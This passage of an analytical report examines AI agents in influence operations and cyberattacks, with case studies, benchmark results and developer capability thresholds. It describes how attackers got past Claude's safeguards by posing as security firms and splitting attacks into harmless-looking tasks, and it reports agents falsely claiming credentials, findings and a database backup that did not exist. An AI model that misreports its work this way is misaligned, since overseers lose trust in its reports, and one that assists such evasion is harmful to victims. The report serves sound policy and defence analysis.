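Developers haven't seen a full loop, but that is only moderate evidence that operators haven't built one, because results come in after an operation goes live, when developers see little of it. Still, developers have seen plenty of operators' work reports and staff assessments, so if operators often asked models to redesign campaigns from audience data, some of those requests would probably have turned up too.

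### One person or a whole audience

The evidence for conversation is much stronger than the evidence for learning from a campaign's results, because it comes from tens of thousands of real people. But learning from results could affect more people. Suppose one agent talks to 1,000 people and shifts each by 12 points, for a total of 12,000. Another agent finds, by trial and error, a way to raise a post's effect from 0.1 to 0.2 points per reader. That adds 100,000 points if the post has a million readers, but only 1,000 if it has 10,000.

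Most covert operations have closer to 10,000 readers than a million, so for now an agent that can hold a conversation would probably help them more than one that learns from results. But in Anthropic's influence cases, content reached the most real people when state media distributed it by radio and television. An agent that learned from results would help such outlets most, although broadcasting gives it fewer immediate signals to learn from than a website does.

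Commercial fraud may be the first place where a model adapts at both scales. Users of the dating-app studio paid for more messages, and those payments directly measured what the studio wanted. By the rule of thumb, its 25,000 users were enough to compare six versions of a persona at once and detect a rise in the share of paying users from 2% to 3%. Anthropic does not report that the studio let Claude run such tests, but the studio had all the data it needed for them.

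## Letting one agent run the whole operation

Suppose the Tarnbridge consultant tells an agent what the bus manufacturer wants, gives it a budget and his accounts, and doesn't look again until the vote. The agent chooses parents over cyclists, writes as the retired driver, finds groups to post in, stops posting when moderators become suspicious, and drops whatever isn't working. It may be no better at any of these stages than the models he used for them separately. Any extra risk comes from joining the stages, which has its own advantages but also lets one mistake spoil every later stage.

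### What joining the stages adds

An agent that runs the whole operation doesn't have to wait for a person. Suppose an intrusion into a computer network takes an agent ten hours and needs four approvals from a hacker. Each approval takes him ten minutes, but he takes six hours on average to get to it because he is asleep or busy. The intrusion then takes almost 35 hours, compared with ten if the agent approves its own steps. Letting the agent do so saves the hacker only 40 minutes of work, but it gives the victim about a day less to notice the attack.

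Agents that keep notes can also start each session with what they found in earlier ones. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, whose agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. The agents continued some of the work, including research into previously unknown flaws, while the hackers were away.

When an agent runs the whole operation, one person can carry out many attacks. One hacktivist who used stolen API keys tracked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

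An operation with fewer staff also has fewer people who might stop it. Suppose each of a troll farm's 20 employees has a 2% chance per year of telling a journalist about it. The chance that at least one of them talks in a given year is 33%, compared with 2% for someone working alone. Removing the operator's own approvals raises the risk of misuse less. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that a human in the loop helps well-meaning users avoid accidents, but a malicious user can approve the attack.

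### How errors accumulate

A long operation fails if any essential step fails. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, ten steps in a row succeed 60% of the time and 30 steps only 21%. An agent does much better if it notices failures and tries again. If a step works with probability *p*, and the agent notices a share *c* of its failures and retries once, the step's chance of success becomes:

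*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

With *p* at 95%, this gives the following chances of finishing:

| Steps | No retries | Notices 80% of failures | Notices every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 89% | 98% |
| 30 | 21% | 70% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 30% | 78% |

Noticing and retrying failed steps can help an agent more than failing less often. An agent that never retries and succeeds at each step 97% of the time finishes a 30-step task only 40% of the time. Retrying helps only if the first failure did no lasting damage. A hacker's agent loses a few seconds when a password doesn't work, but the consultant's agent can't take back an email that made the newspaper's editor suspicious.

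The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven that failed. If all steps were equally hard and a single failure ended an attempt, its success rate would imply a reliability of about 96% per step, and failed attempts would average only about 12 steps. The risk of failure therefore probably wasn't even across the steps. A few hard steps late in the attack seem to have stopped the model, and a new model that can complete them could improve very suddenly.

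### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to carry out most of the steps of a cyberattack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

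People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, which involved extracting a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. Someone who spends ten minutes on review for every four hours of an agent's work could in principle supervise about two dozen intrusions at once, provided the reviews don't overlap.

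The 80–90% figure is the AI's share of the work in this campaign. It doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show how much work a human team would have needed for the same result. Agents can test thousands of possibilities that an experienced hacker would have skipped, which raises the AI's share without adding to what the attack achieves.

Claude also reported successes it hadn't had. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False claims about credentials are easier to fix, because an agent can test a password by trying to log in. To know whether a document is secret or valuable, it has to understand what the spies want and what they already have.

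To get Claude to cooperate, the hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and their software divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Having to hide the purpose limits how far an operator can safely combine the stages of an attack when using a commercial model. An agent that makes all the decisions has to know the operation's purpose, which gives it more reason to refuse. Operators who hide the purpose therefore have to make some of the decisions themselves or leave them to ordinary software.

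### The decisions people kept

By September 2026, Anthropic had found this way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available attack software now provides much of what the Chinese group had to build itself. The Russian espionage group used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access and copy victims' files without human involvement. People still played a large role in choosing targets, making money and reviewing results.

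A simple explanation, based on the labour formula, is that delegating these decisions saves only minutes of work, while a bad one can waste days or attract the police. That reasoning fails when an operator runs hundreds of attacks, because the minutes add up and each target matters less.

Software is already taking over some of these decisions. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for credentials that developers had left inside. The affiliate chose the method, which then determined the victims by finding whichever companies had made that mistake. The Chinese-speaking hackers' reconnaissance software added to its own list of targets after each round, and another system scored the collected documents before anyone read them. So people may choose only the type of victim, while software picks the actual organisations.

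Of the three, making money seems to rely most on human operators. Attackers have to negotiate with victims, find buyers for stolen data and collect payment without revealing who they are. These tasks depend on other people's choices, which is also why SaferAI estimated that AI adds so little to the payment step.

### A ransomware attack without a saved key

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first ransomware attack that a language model had run from start to finish (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The attacker, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, entered a server through a known flaw, searched it for credentials and moved to a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items there, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

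There is strong evidence that a model carried out these steps. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code, full of comments explaining the reasons for each action. After one failed login, the attacker worked out the probable cause and sent a corrected 15-line program within 31 seconds. Other corrections were also specific to the error, whereas a fixed script would have repeated the same command or stopped.

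It is much less certain that the model made all the decisions. Sysdig could not see what instructions the operator had given the model. It also did not see the attacker steal the administrator credentials used to connect to the database server, so a person may have supplied them and chosen the victim. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, believes a person was still directing the model and did not seem very skilled.

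The attack was poorly set up to make money. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not recover the files even by paying. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had backed up the deleted databases, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The payment address in the ransom note belongs to a real wallet and is also a standard example in Bitcoin documentation. Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled the wallet or the model had reproduced the address from its training data. If the model chose the address, the operator had left monetisation to the agent and may have had no way to collect a ransom.

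Clark mentions planted text and files in a "jail", which suggests that the first server was a decoy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, the attacker later re-entered the same server with a program aimed at about 180 types of file used in machine learning. If the server was a decoy, neither the agent nor its operator seems to have realised it. An experienced criminal who reviewed the results might have noticed the decoy and would almost certainly have noticed the missing key.

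### Does autonomy make an attack more harmful?

The four-factor risk equation offers a way to test Anthropic's view that autonomy and harm are separate axes. Autonomy raises the number of actors and attempts, while severity is the harm per success. In an invented example, autonomy leaves the severity of a team's attacks unchanged but still raises the total harm:

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
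|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled team directing every step | 10 | 20% | $5 million | $10 million |
| The same team with autonomous agents | 40 | 20% | $5 million | $40 million |
| 50 newcomers with autonomous agents | 5,000 in total | 2% | $100,000 | $10 million |

Comparing individual incidents would show that the skilled team's attacks were equally severe with and without agents, and that the newcomers' highly automated attacks were minor. Yet agents quadrupled the skilled team's total harm, and the newcomers together did as much damage as that team had done without agents. Anthropic is therefore right about single incidents, but its argument is not a reason to worry less about autonomy overall.

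Cheaper attempts also change who becomes a victim. If an attack costs $2,500 in skilled labour and works one time in 20, a criminal needs to make more than $50,000 from each success to profit. If an agent can make the same attempt for $168 with the same success rate, the criminal needs only a little more than $3,360. Small firms that were not worth attacking become profitable targets, so the average harm per success may fall while the total rises.

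Autonomy probably also makes some operations more harmful. After breaking into a software provider, one ShinyHunters affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. A small gang working by hand might have run out of time or patience long before reaching that many. In the JadePuffer case, an unsupervised mistake, the missing key, turned extortion into permanent destruction.

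Anthropic observed that people directed every step of several of the worst intrusions, but autonomy itself could still make an attack worse. Skilled attackers may stay in control because their victims are valuable, and attacks on such victims would be severe in any case. Testing for an effect of autonomy would require comparing similar attackers and victims at different levels of autonomy, and a set of notable cases is too small and varied for that.

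### A doctrine file and three planning offices

Influence operations have also started to use persistent instructions. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a master doctrine file gave Claude the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator profiled European lawmakers, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one, and researched UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

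The operator also had Claude write testimony that did not mention the UAE, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview mentions testimony delivered in a live session, but its detailed case study says the company could not confirm whether any of the testimony reached its audience. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three because the accounts were active on several platforms.

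The file let one person keep five lines of work consistent, which would normally take a small staff. The operator, not Claude, was in charge, and had chosen the enemy and the aim in advance, supplied the topics and managed all five lines. The file was also a liability, because it named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to help design the organisation that would run their campaigns. Claude produced operating manuals, systems of personas, target databases, early-warning procedures and schedules for amplifying posts. It also prepared a nine-part foreign influence plan for an organisation under Iran's culture ministry. Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

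If a model writes a manual telling staff which audiences to approach and when to post, its design decisions can influence thousands of later choices that people make without it. But organisations often ignore their manuals, and Anthropic does not show how closely these institutions followed Claude's. One of them already had a content factory with dozens of activists and ran paid campaigns on more than 100 Iranian channels. Its reach came largely from those people and channels, so the planning documents are better evidence that Claude saved office work than that it increased the institution's influence.

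Anthropic also points out that shared instructions let people produce content without coordinating with each other or even knowing who the others are. That makes an operation harder to expose from within, because a writer who knows only her own assignments has little to tell a journalist.

### Testing whole attacks

Early tests of agent misuse mostly measured whether agents would comply with harmful requests. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) gave agents 110 malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, with simulated tools. It measured how often they refused and whether they could still do the work after a prompt bypassed their safety training. Several leading models complied with many of the requests even without such a prompt. But the tasks were short, so the benchmark could not show whether an agent would keep working toward a goal for hours or recover from a setback.

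Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on CyScenarioBench, a newer test in which a model has to plan a full attack, adapt it and recover from failures along the way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 59% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once. The two results aren't directly comparable, because solving a challenge once in several tries is easier than succeeding reliably, but the gap is consistent with a model being able to carry out most parts of an attack and still often failing to complete one.

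The software around a model also affects its score. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap. An operator may therefore be able to join the stages of an attack using a model that failed the test by itself. Developers who test only the model without a harness will underestimate what people can do with it.

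The most demanding published result, from December 2026, is in AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test used a simulated company network with stronger security than the 32-step one and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

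GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of doing the same, so the result is strong evidence that Astra's success rate on this network is high, but not that it is close to 100%. The test conditions also made the task easier, because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

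The missing defenders may matter less than they seem to, because a faster attack leaves less time for detection. Suppose a noisy agent has a 10% chance of being caught in each hour of a 5.3-hour attack. It would escape detection 57% of the time. A careful human team with a 1% chance of being caught each hour would escape only 45% of the time if it needed 80 hours. These detection rates are invented, and a good security team might catch an agent within minutes. A test against real defenders would have to measure both how easy the agent is to notice and how long it takes.

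### What hacking results imply for influence operations

In hacking, completing the task is nearly the same as doing the harm. Booz Allen could score attacks from network traffic and computer logs without relying on the models' own reports. A hacking agent can use much of the same evidence to check its progress, because it can tell whether it has gained access to a server. An agent trying to change a Tarnbridge parent's mind about the tram has no log that shows whether it succeeded.

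An agent could therefore complete every task in an influence operation without influencing anyone. The French agency had websites, fictitious journalists, thousands of articles and accounts to share them, but there was no sign of a real audience. The operation would still have scored highly on a test that counted finished tasks.

Suppose a campaign has ten essential steps, each with a 95% chance of success. By the retry formula, if the agent can check every step and retry each failure once, the campaign succeeds 98% of the time. If it can check only five, such as whether an account works or a post is online, the figure falls to 76%. Even that is too optimistic, because the unchecked steps include choosing a receptive audience and seeming trustworthy, and few propagandists manage those 95% of the time. A failure in one of these steps also doesn't stop the operation, so the agent may keep posting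 for months without an audience.

An agent that can take over a network in five hours can probably also set up websites, manage accounts and replace any that platforms suspend. These skills would help operators who have money and a message but no technical staff, though they would help much less with persuading an editor to trust a stranger.

Even people who want agents to run such campaigns leave some decisions to humans. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke urges the United States to use agents in information operations abroad, and argues that choosing the right audience and moment matters as much as the content. He proposes that agents find sources, follow what people are discussing and suggest when and where to publish, while humans verify the sources and keep several points of control. Yayboke is an executive at the AI company FilterLabs.AI, so he has a commercial reason to be optimistic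 about agents. He offers no evidence that they would choose audiences or timing better than an experienced propagandist.

Operators might get around the lack of feedback by running many campaigns and letting most of them fail. If one campaign in 200 breaks out by luck, running ten gives a 5% chance of at least one breakout, and running 500 gives a 92% chance. The agent doesn't need to understand why the successful one worked. Running campaigns at this scale would be a much larger change than faster writing, but it requires 500 sets of believable accounts and 500 different audiences. If the campaigns share hosting or payments, investigators who find one may find the rest.

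Hacking could also solve part of the distribution problem. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report broke into a media outlet and planted code that ran in its readers' browsers. The hacktivist used the code to profile thousands of visitors and look for the editors' logins, not to publish propaganda. But someone who controlled a trusted outlet's website or accounts could reach its readers without convincing an editor, at least until the outlet noticed.

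For these reasons, an end-to-end evaluation of influence operations can't simply copy the design of a hacking test. Simulated readers make success easy to count but, like El and Zou's simulated audiences, may respond differently from real people. Real readers would provide better evidence, but researchers would need to get their consent, measure their opinions before and after the campaign, and let it run for weeks. People who know they are in a study may also read more attentively than they would at home.

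## Setting capability thresholds stage by stage

A test result changes what a developer does only if the developer has decided beforehand what result is too high. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish thresholds, mostly for weapons, hacking and AI research. None of the three companies appears to have a threshold for a single stage of an influence operation, but the evidence on bottlenecks is good enough to sketch how one would work.

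### From a harm to a threshold

Setting a threshold starts with choosing a measurable harm. "Manipulated elections" is too vague to test, but testers can count how many communities pass on a false claim about voting. The choice of harm also determines what the test can find. For example, a developer worried about manipulation of ten million readers will design a different test from one worried about three parliamentary aides.

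Next, the developer finds the stage that limits this harm, using estimates of costs and success rates like those for cyberattacks. For most influence operations, that stage is distribution. The developer then names an ability that would remove the limit. Testers can observe whether an agent "gets strangers who run groups or newsletters to pass on content," whereas "good at distribution" is again too vague.

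People then attempt the task with and without the model. The result depends on what the people without it are allowed to use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares misuse with a world that has no generative AI. One biological tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline reveals gradual increases. If each of five releases adds 15% to the harm possible with the previous one, no single release looks alarming, yet together they double it. A comparison with today's other models instead shows whether holding back this particular release would help.

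The developer also needs a safety margin, because tests usually underestimate what determined users can do. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. The last step is to add safeguards for the stage in question.

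### An illustrative test for distribution

The following test and all its numbers are invented. A simulated platform has 20,000 users in 200 communities, moderators who suspend suspicious accounts, and 50 newsletters with editors. Every participant gets the same 30 accounts, the same budget, the same ten articles about a referendum in a fictional city, and four simulated weeks. The testers supply the articles so that better writing isn't mistaken for better distribution. An attempt succeeds if users outside the 30 accounts pass on the articles' main claim in at least ten communities.

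| Who distributes the articles | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary software | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| People who decide, with a model that carries out their decisions | 6 of 50 | 12% |
| The model alone | 11 of 50 | 22% |

Delegating the tasks adds two percentage points, and delegating the decisions adds another ten. Suppose the developer has set its limit at 30%, three times what people achieve without the model. If the model scores 22% in only 50 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%, so it may exceed the limit. The developer can narrow that range cheaply by running the model more times, since only the human groups are expensive to repeat. If the model still succeeded 22% of the time in 500 attempts, the range would shrink to between 18% and 26%.

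Other uncertainties remain however many attempts are run. Operators may build better software around the model, which could raise its success rate by half, and updates might raise it by another 30% before the next test. Dividing the 30% limit by 1.5 and then by 1.3 gives an alert level of about 15%. The model's success rate is already well above that, so the developer should prepare safeguards now.

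Most of the gain came from the model's decisions, so filtering its text would be a poor safeguard. The developer could instead verify the identity of customers who connect agents to social media accounts, limit how many personas one customer can run, and look for agents that approach many editors under different names. Testers would then repeat the experiment with these safeguards on and try to get around them.

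### What the test would miss

Simulated editors may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. The developer could check by running past campaigns through the platform. If the fake Iranian journalists' articles did no better in the simulation than their social media comments, the simulation would be missing whatever made real editors useful to them.

Four weeks is also too short to show whether an agent can build up a research centre's reputation or manage employees for a year. The test leaves out bribes and salaries, and an operation that won over three parliamentary aides would count as a failure. The result also depends on who takes part. If professional propagandists already succeeded 22% of the time without a model, the same agent would save them work but not raise their success rate, while it would more than double the rate for the people in the table.

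Anthropic has run the closest real equivalent. Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it tested for the first time whether models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos test, describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and opponents who push back. One of the two scenarios involved voter suppression. The testers used a version of the model that had received less harm-avoidance training, because refusals would have hidden what it could do.

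That test covers a whole campaign, which makes it more realistic than a test of distribution alone but less useful for finding a dangerous stage. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of four stages and 10% of the time at the fifth. It would complete the whole operation about 7% of the time and pass a safety test with a limit of 30%. But if a person takes over the fifth stage and succeeds 60% of the time, the operation succeeds 39% of the time. An end-to-end evaluation can therefore miss a model that is already dangerous when a person handles its weakest stage.

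### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, included a threshold for persuasion. A model at the highest level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Models that beat elite debaters are still far from that, since most of their effect on opinion disappears within months. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer has a persuasion threshold and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

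OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet the new criteria. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. An influence operation usually works slowly, and its victims can sometimes be told the truth afterwards. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

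Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considered the persuasion category one of the strengths of the framework's first version and objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a subject for further research.

Tracking a risk can lead a company to slow development, as the cybersecurity category shows. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and it was also dealing with a security incident involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, a halt to its largest planned training run, and extra monitoring whenever Astra used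 tools. OpenAI later confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. The framework would not require similar steps for a model that was extremely good at running influence operations.

OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework, but the changes it described concern security, monitoring and alignment. The 2025 version still seems to be the latest.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

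Google DeepMind has a threshold for what it calls harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a lot.

The definition applies to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so it fits a persuasive chatbot or an agent that befriends people through a persona. It fits an agent that places articles in newspapers much less well, because the readers never interact with the model. Google DeepMind could therefore rate a model as safe under this definition even if the model removed the usual bottleneck in influence operations.

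In September 2025, the company said it had developed new evaluations with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later published a three-phase method for studying manipulation by AI models. Researchers first measure participants' attitudes. They then randomly assign each person to material without AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it. Finally, they measure attitudes again, look for changes in behaviour, and tell participants what the study was about. The researchers measure both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it.

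The comparison with non-AI material is a strength because it lets the researchers estimate what the model adds. But the threshold has no number, so the company must judge what counts as a substantial change. Opinion might shift by 13 points on the day and two points after several months, and the wording doesn't specify which figure counts. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment and having limited external accountability.

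### Anthropic's two frameworks

The thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not influence operations. The policy concerns the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it introduced in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. The framework's list of risks did not initially include manipulation. By July 2026, the list included harmful manipulation, and Anthropic described a tiered system for evaluating the listed risks. The company said the framework served SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so the addition may well have been a response to European rules.

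Anthropic's influence tests measure both ability and safeguards. The simulated campaign measures ability. An Anthropic system card, the document that describes a model's tests, lists "malicious agentic influence campaigns" alongside misuse of coding agents. A separate set of simulated conversations measures safeguards by following the step-by-step tactics of influence operators. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations and Opus 4.7 in 94%. Good results in these conversations can't show that a model lacks the ability to run an influence campaign, and a threshold has to be based on that ability if it is meant to cover users who get around the safeguards.

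### European and Californian rules

*AI Act Documents* explains that the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice offers providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). They must also set clear, measurable thresholds for every systemic risk they identify and explain how they use those thresholds, as the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes.

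OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company presents as its public summary for the code, comes close on definitions, explicitly including influence operations and election interference under harmful manipulation. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That argument is reasonable, but the public summary still lacks the measurable threshold that the code calls for. The full framework that OpenAI maintains for regulators may contain more.

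SB 53 is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing certain acts without meaningful human supervision. Those acts are cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

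An influence operation could change the result of an election without meeting this definition. Even a hoax that started a deadly panic would normally fall outside it, because spreading a false story is not on the list. Fraud comes closer, since an unsupervised agent that tricks people out of their savings might be committing theft. But at $10,000 per victim, the agent would need to defraud more than 100,000 people in what the law counts as one incident to meet the definition.

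### Tests and thresholds by stage

Anthropic's tiers apply to manipulation as a whole, so the table includes only thresholds that fit a particular stage. Adaptation has two rows because the evidence for its two forms differs so much.

| Stage | Public test | Threshold for influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Phishing experiments, though none compares a model's choice of victims with a person's | None |
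| Content generation | Experiments on persuasive text and consistent personas | None since OpenAI dropped persuasion |
| Distribution | Only within Anthropic's simulated campaign | None |
| Evasion | Detection studies, and moderation within Anthropic's simulated campaign | None, though OpenAI's cyber tiers mention avoiding discovery |
| Adaptation to one person | Persuasion experiments, including Google DeepMind's | Google DeepMind's exploratory level |
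| Adaptation to a campaign's results | None for this ability alone | None |

Researchers have tested writing and conversation much more than distribution, probably because they can pay volunteers to read a message or talk to a chatbot and get a result the same day. A single threshold can cover several stages, as it does in cybersecurity. OpenAI's second cyber tier covers models that help small groups by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and its examples include long, stealthy campaigns. A similar tier for influence operations could cover models that let a small group place content in real outlets without local contacts.

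### A refused plan that went ahead

One objection to any threshold is that an operator can use a different model. In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and would soon become Japan's prime minister. The draft plan had six parts, including negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents, and anger about the cost of living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help.

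Two weeks later, the same person asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had dropped one of its six themes, Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. It found no YouTube video from the campaign with more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the operators, platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

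The refusal did not stop the campaign, and it is less clear whether it weakened the campaign. In November, accounts began using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, so the original wording may have been clumsy in a way ChatGPT could have fixed. But better Japanese would not have replaced the lost accounts or attracted an audience. The operators also had a detailed plan already, so ChatGPT's advice might have added little.

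The person claimed that 300 operators worked on such campaigns in one province and that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this. In any case, a threshold that leads only to refusals will do little to stop an organisation with hundreds of staff and its own models.

Testers can partly address this problem by allowing the same substitution. In the distribution test, they could give both the people and the agent access to a good open-weight model. The new model could then find suitable outlets while the open-weight model wrote whatever the new one refused to write. The difference in success would show what the new model adds to a realistic set of tools. A test of the new model alone would miss combinations in which each model does only the part it does not refuse.

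### When open-weight models catch up

Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model becomes much less useful once an open-weight model has the same capability. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. The gap may be smaller for persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

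Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. That is a sound way to estimate the effect of one release, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Anthropic's policy limits this argument in two ways. The company promises to acknowledge a large absolute risk even when its own contribution is small, and its board must approve the risk report if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

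A threshold can still be useful when safeguards will hold for only a few months, because it gives warning. Suppose platforms need six months to prepare for agents that can pitch articles convincingly. If open-weight models follow closed ones after three months, a warning issued when a closed model reaches the threshold comes three months too late. The alert level therefore has to be low enough that a closed model reaches it three months earlier. Safeguards that hold for three months can also be enough to cover an election campaign.

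### Watching accounts instead

A more fundamental objection is that the harm depends mostly on the actor. In OpenAI's example from the Russian network Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, ChatGPT wrote tweets from a single prompt. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one with 827 followers got 57.

No test of ChatGPT could have predicted that difference, but an investigator who looked at who was using it might have, which supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring. Investigators can see signs of intent, connect several harmless-looking requests, and act against a single network without restricting other customers. Monitoring also makes repeated attempts risky. Opus 4.7 failed in 6% of the simulated conversations. If each attempt had the same chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who made 20 independent attempts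 would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, but would probably also leave a long record of refused requests.

How much harm monitoring prevents depends on which actors it can catch. Suppose five well-equipped organisations cause 90% of the harm from influence operations, 500 small groups cause the rest, and a new closed model doubles the harm each of them does. Finding and banning the five organisations would prevent 90% of the increase. But they are the most likely to have the staff and computers to run an open-weight model. If all five switch to one and it serves them just as well, banning every small group would prevent only 10% of the increase. A threshold that restricts the closed model wouldn't stop the five organisations either. The remaining defences would be the platforms that remove accounts and the editors who check who is writing to them.

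Monitoring also takes computing power, and a threshold can determine when that is justified. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system for training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A developer could use light monitoring for ordinary models and reserve checks that need more computing power for agents that score above the alert level on the distribution test.

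The case for relying mainly on monitoring is fairly strong when influence operations run through a company's own service. The harm usually builds up over weeks or months, so investigators have time to act. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for not requiring its most expensive security measures at its manipulation level. The case is much weaker for a developer that plans to publish a model's weights. Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer has no accounts to monitor and can't add safeguards, so it has to decide before the release how much capability is too much.
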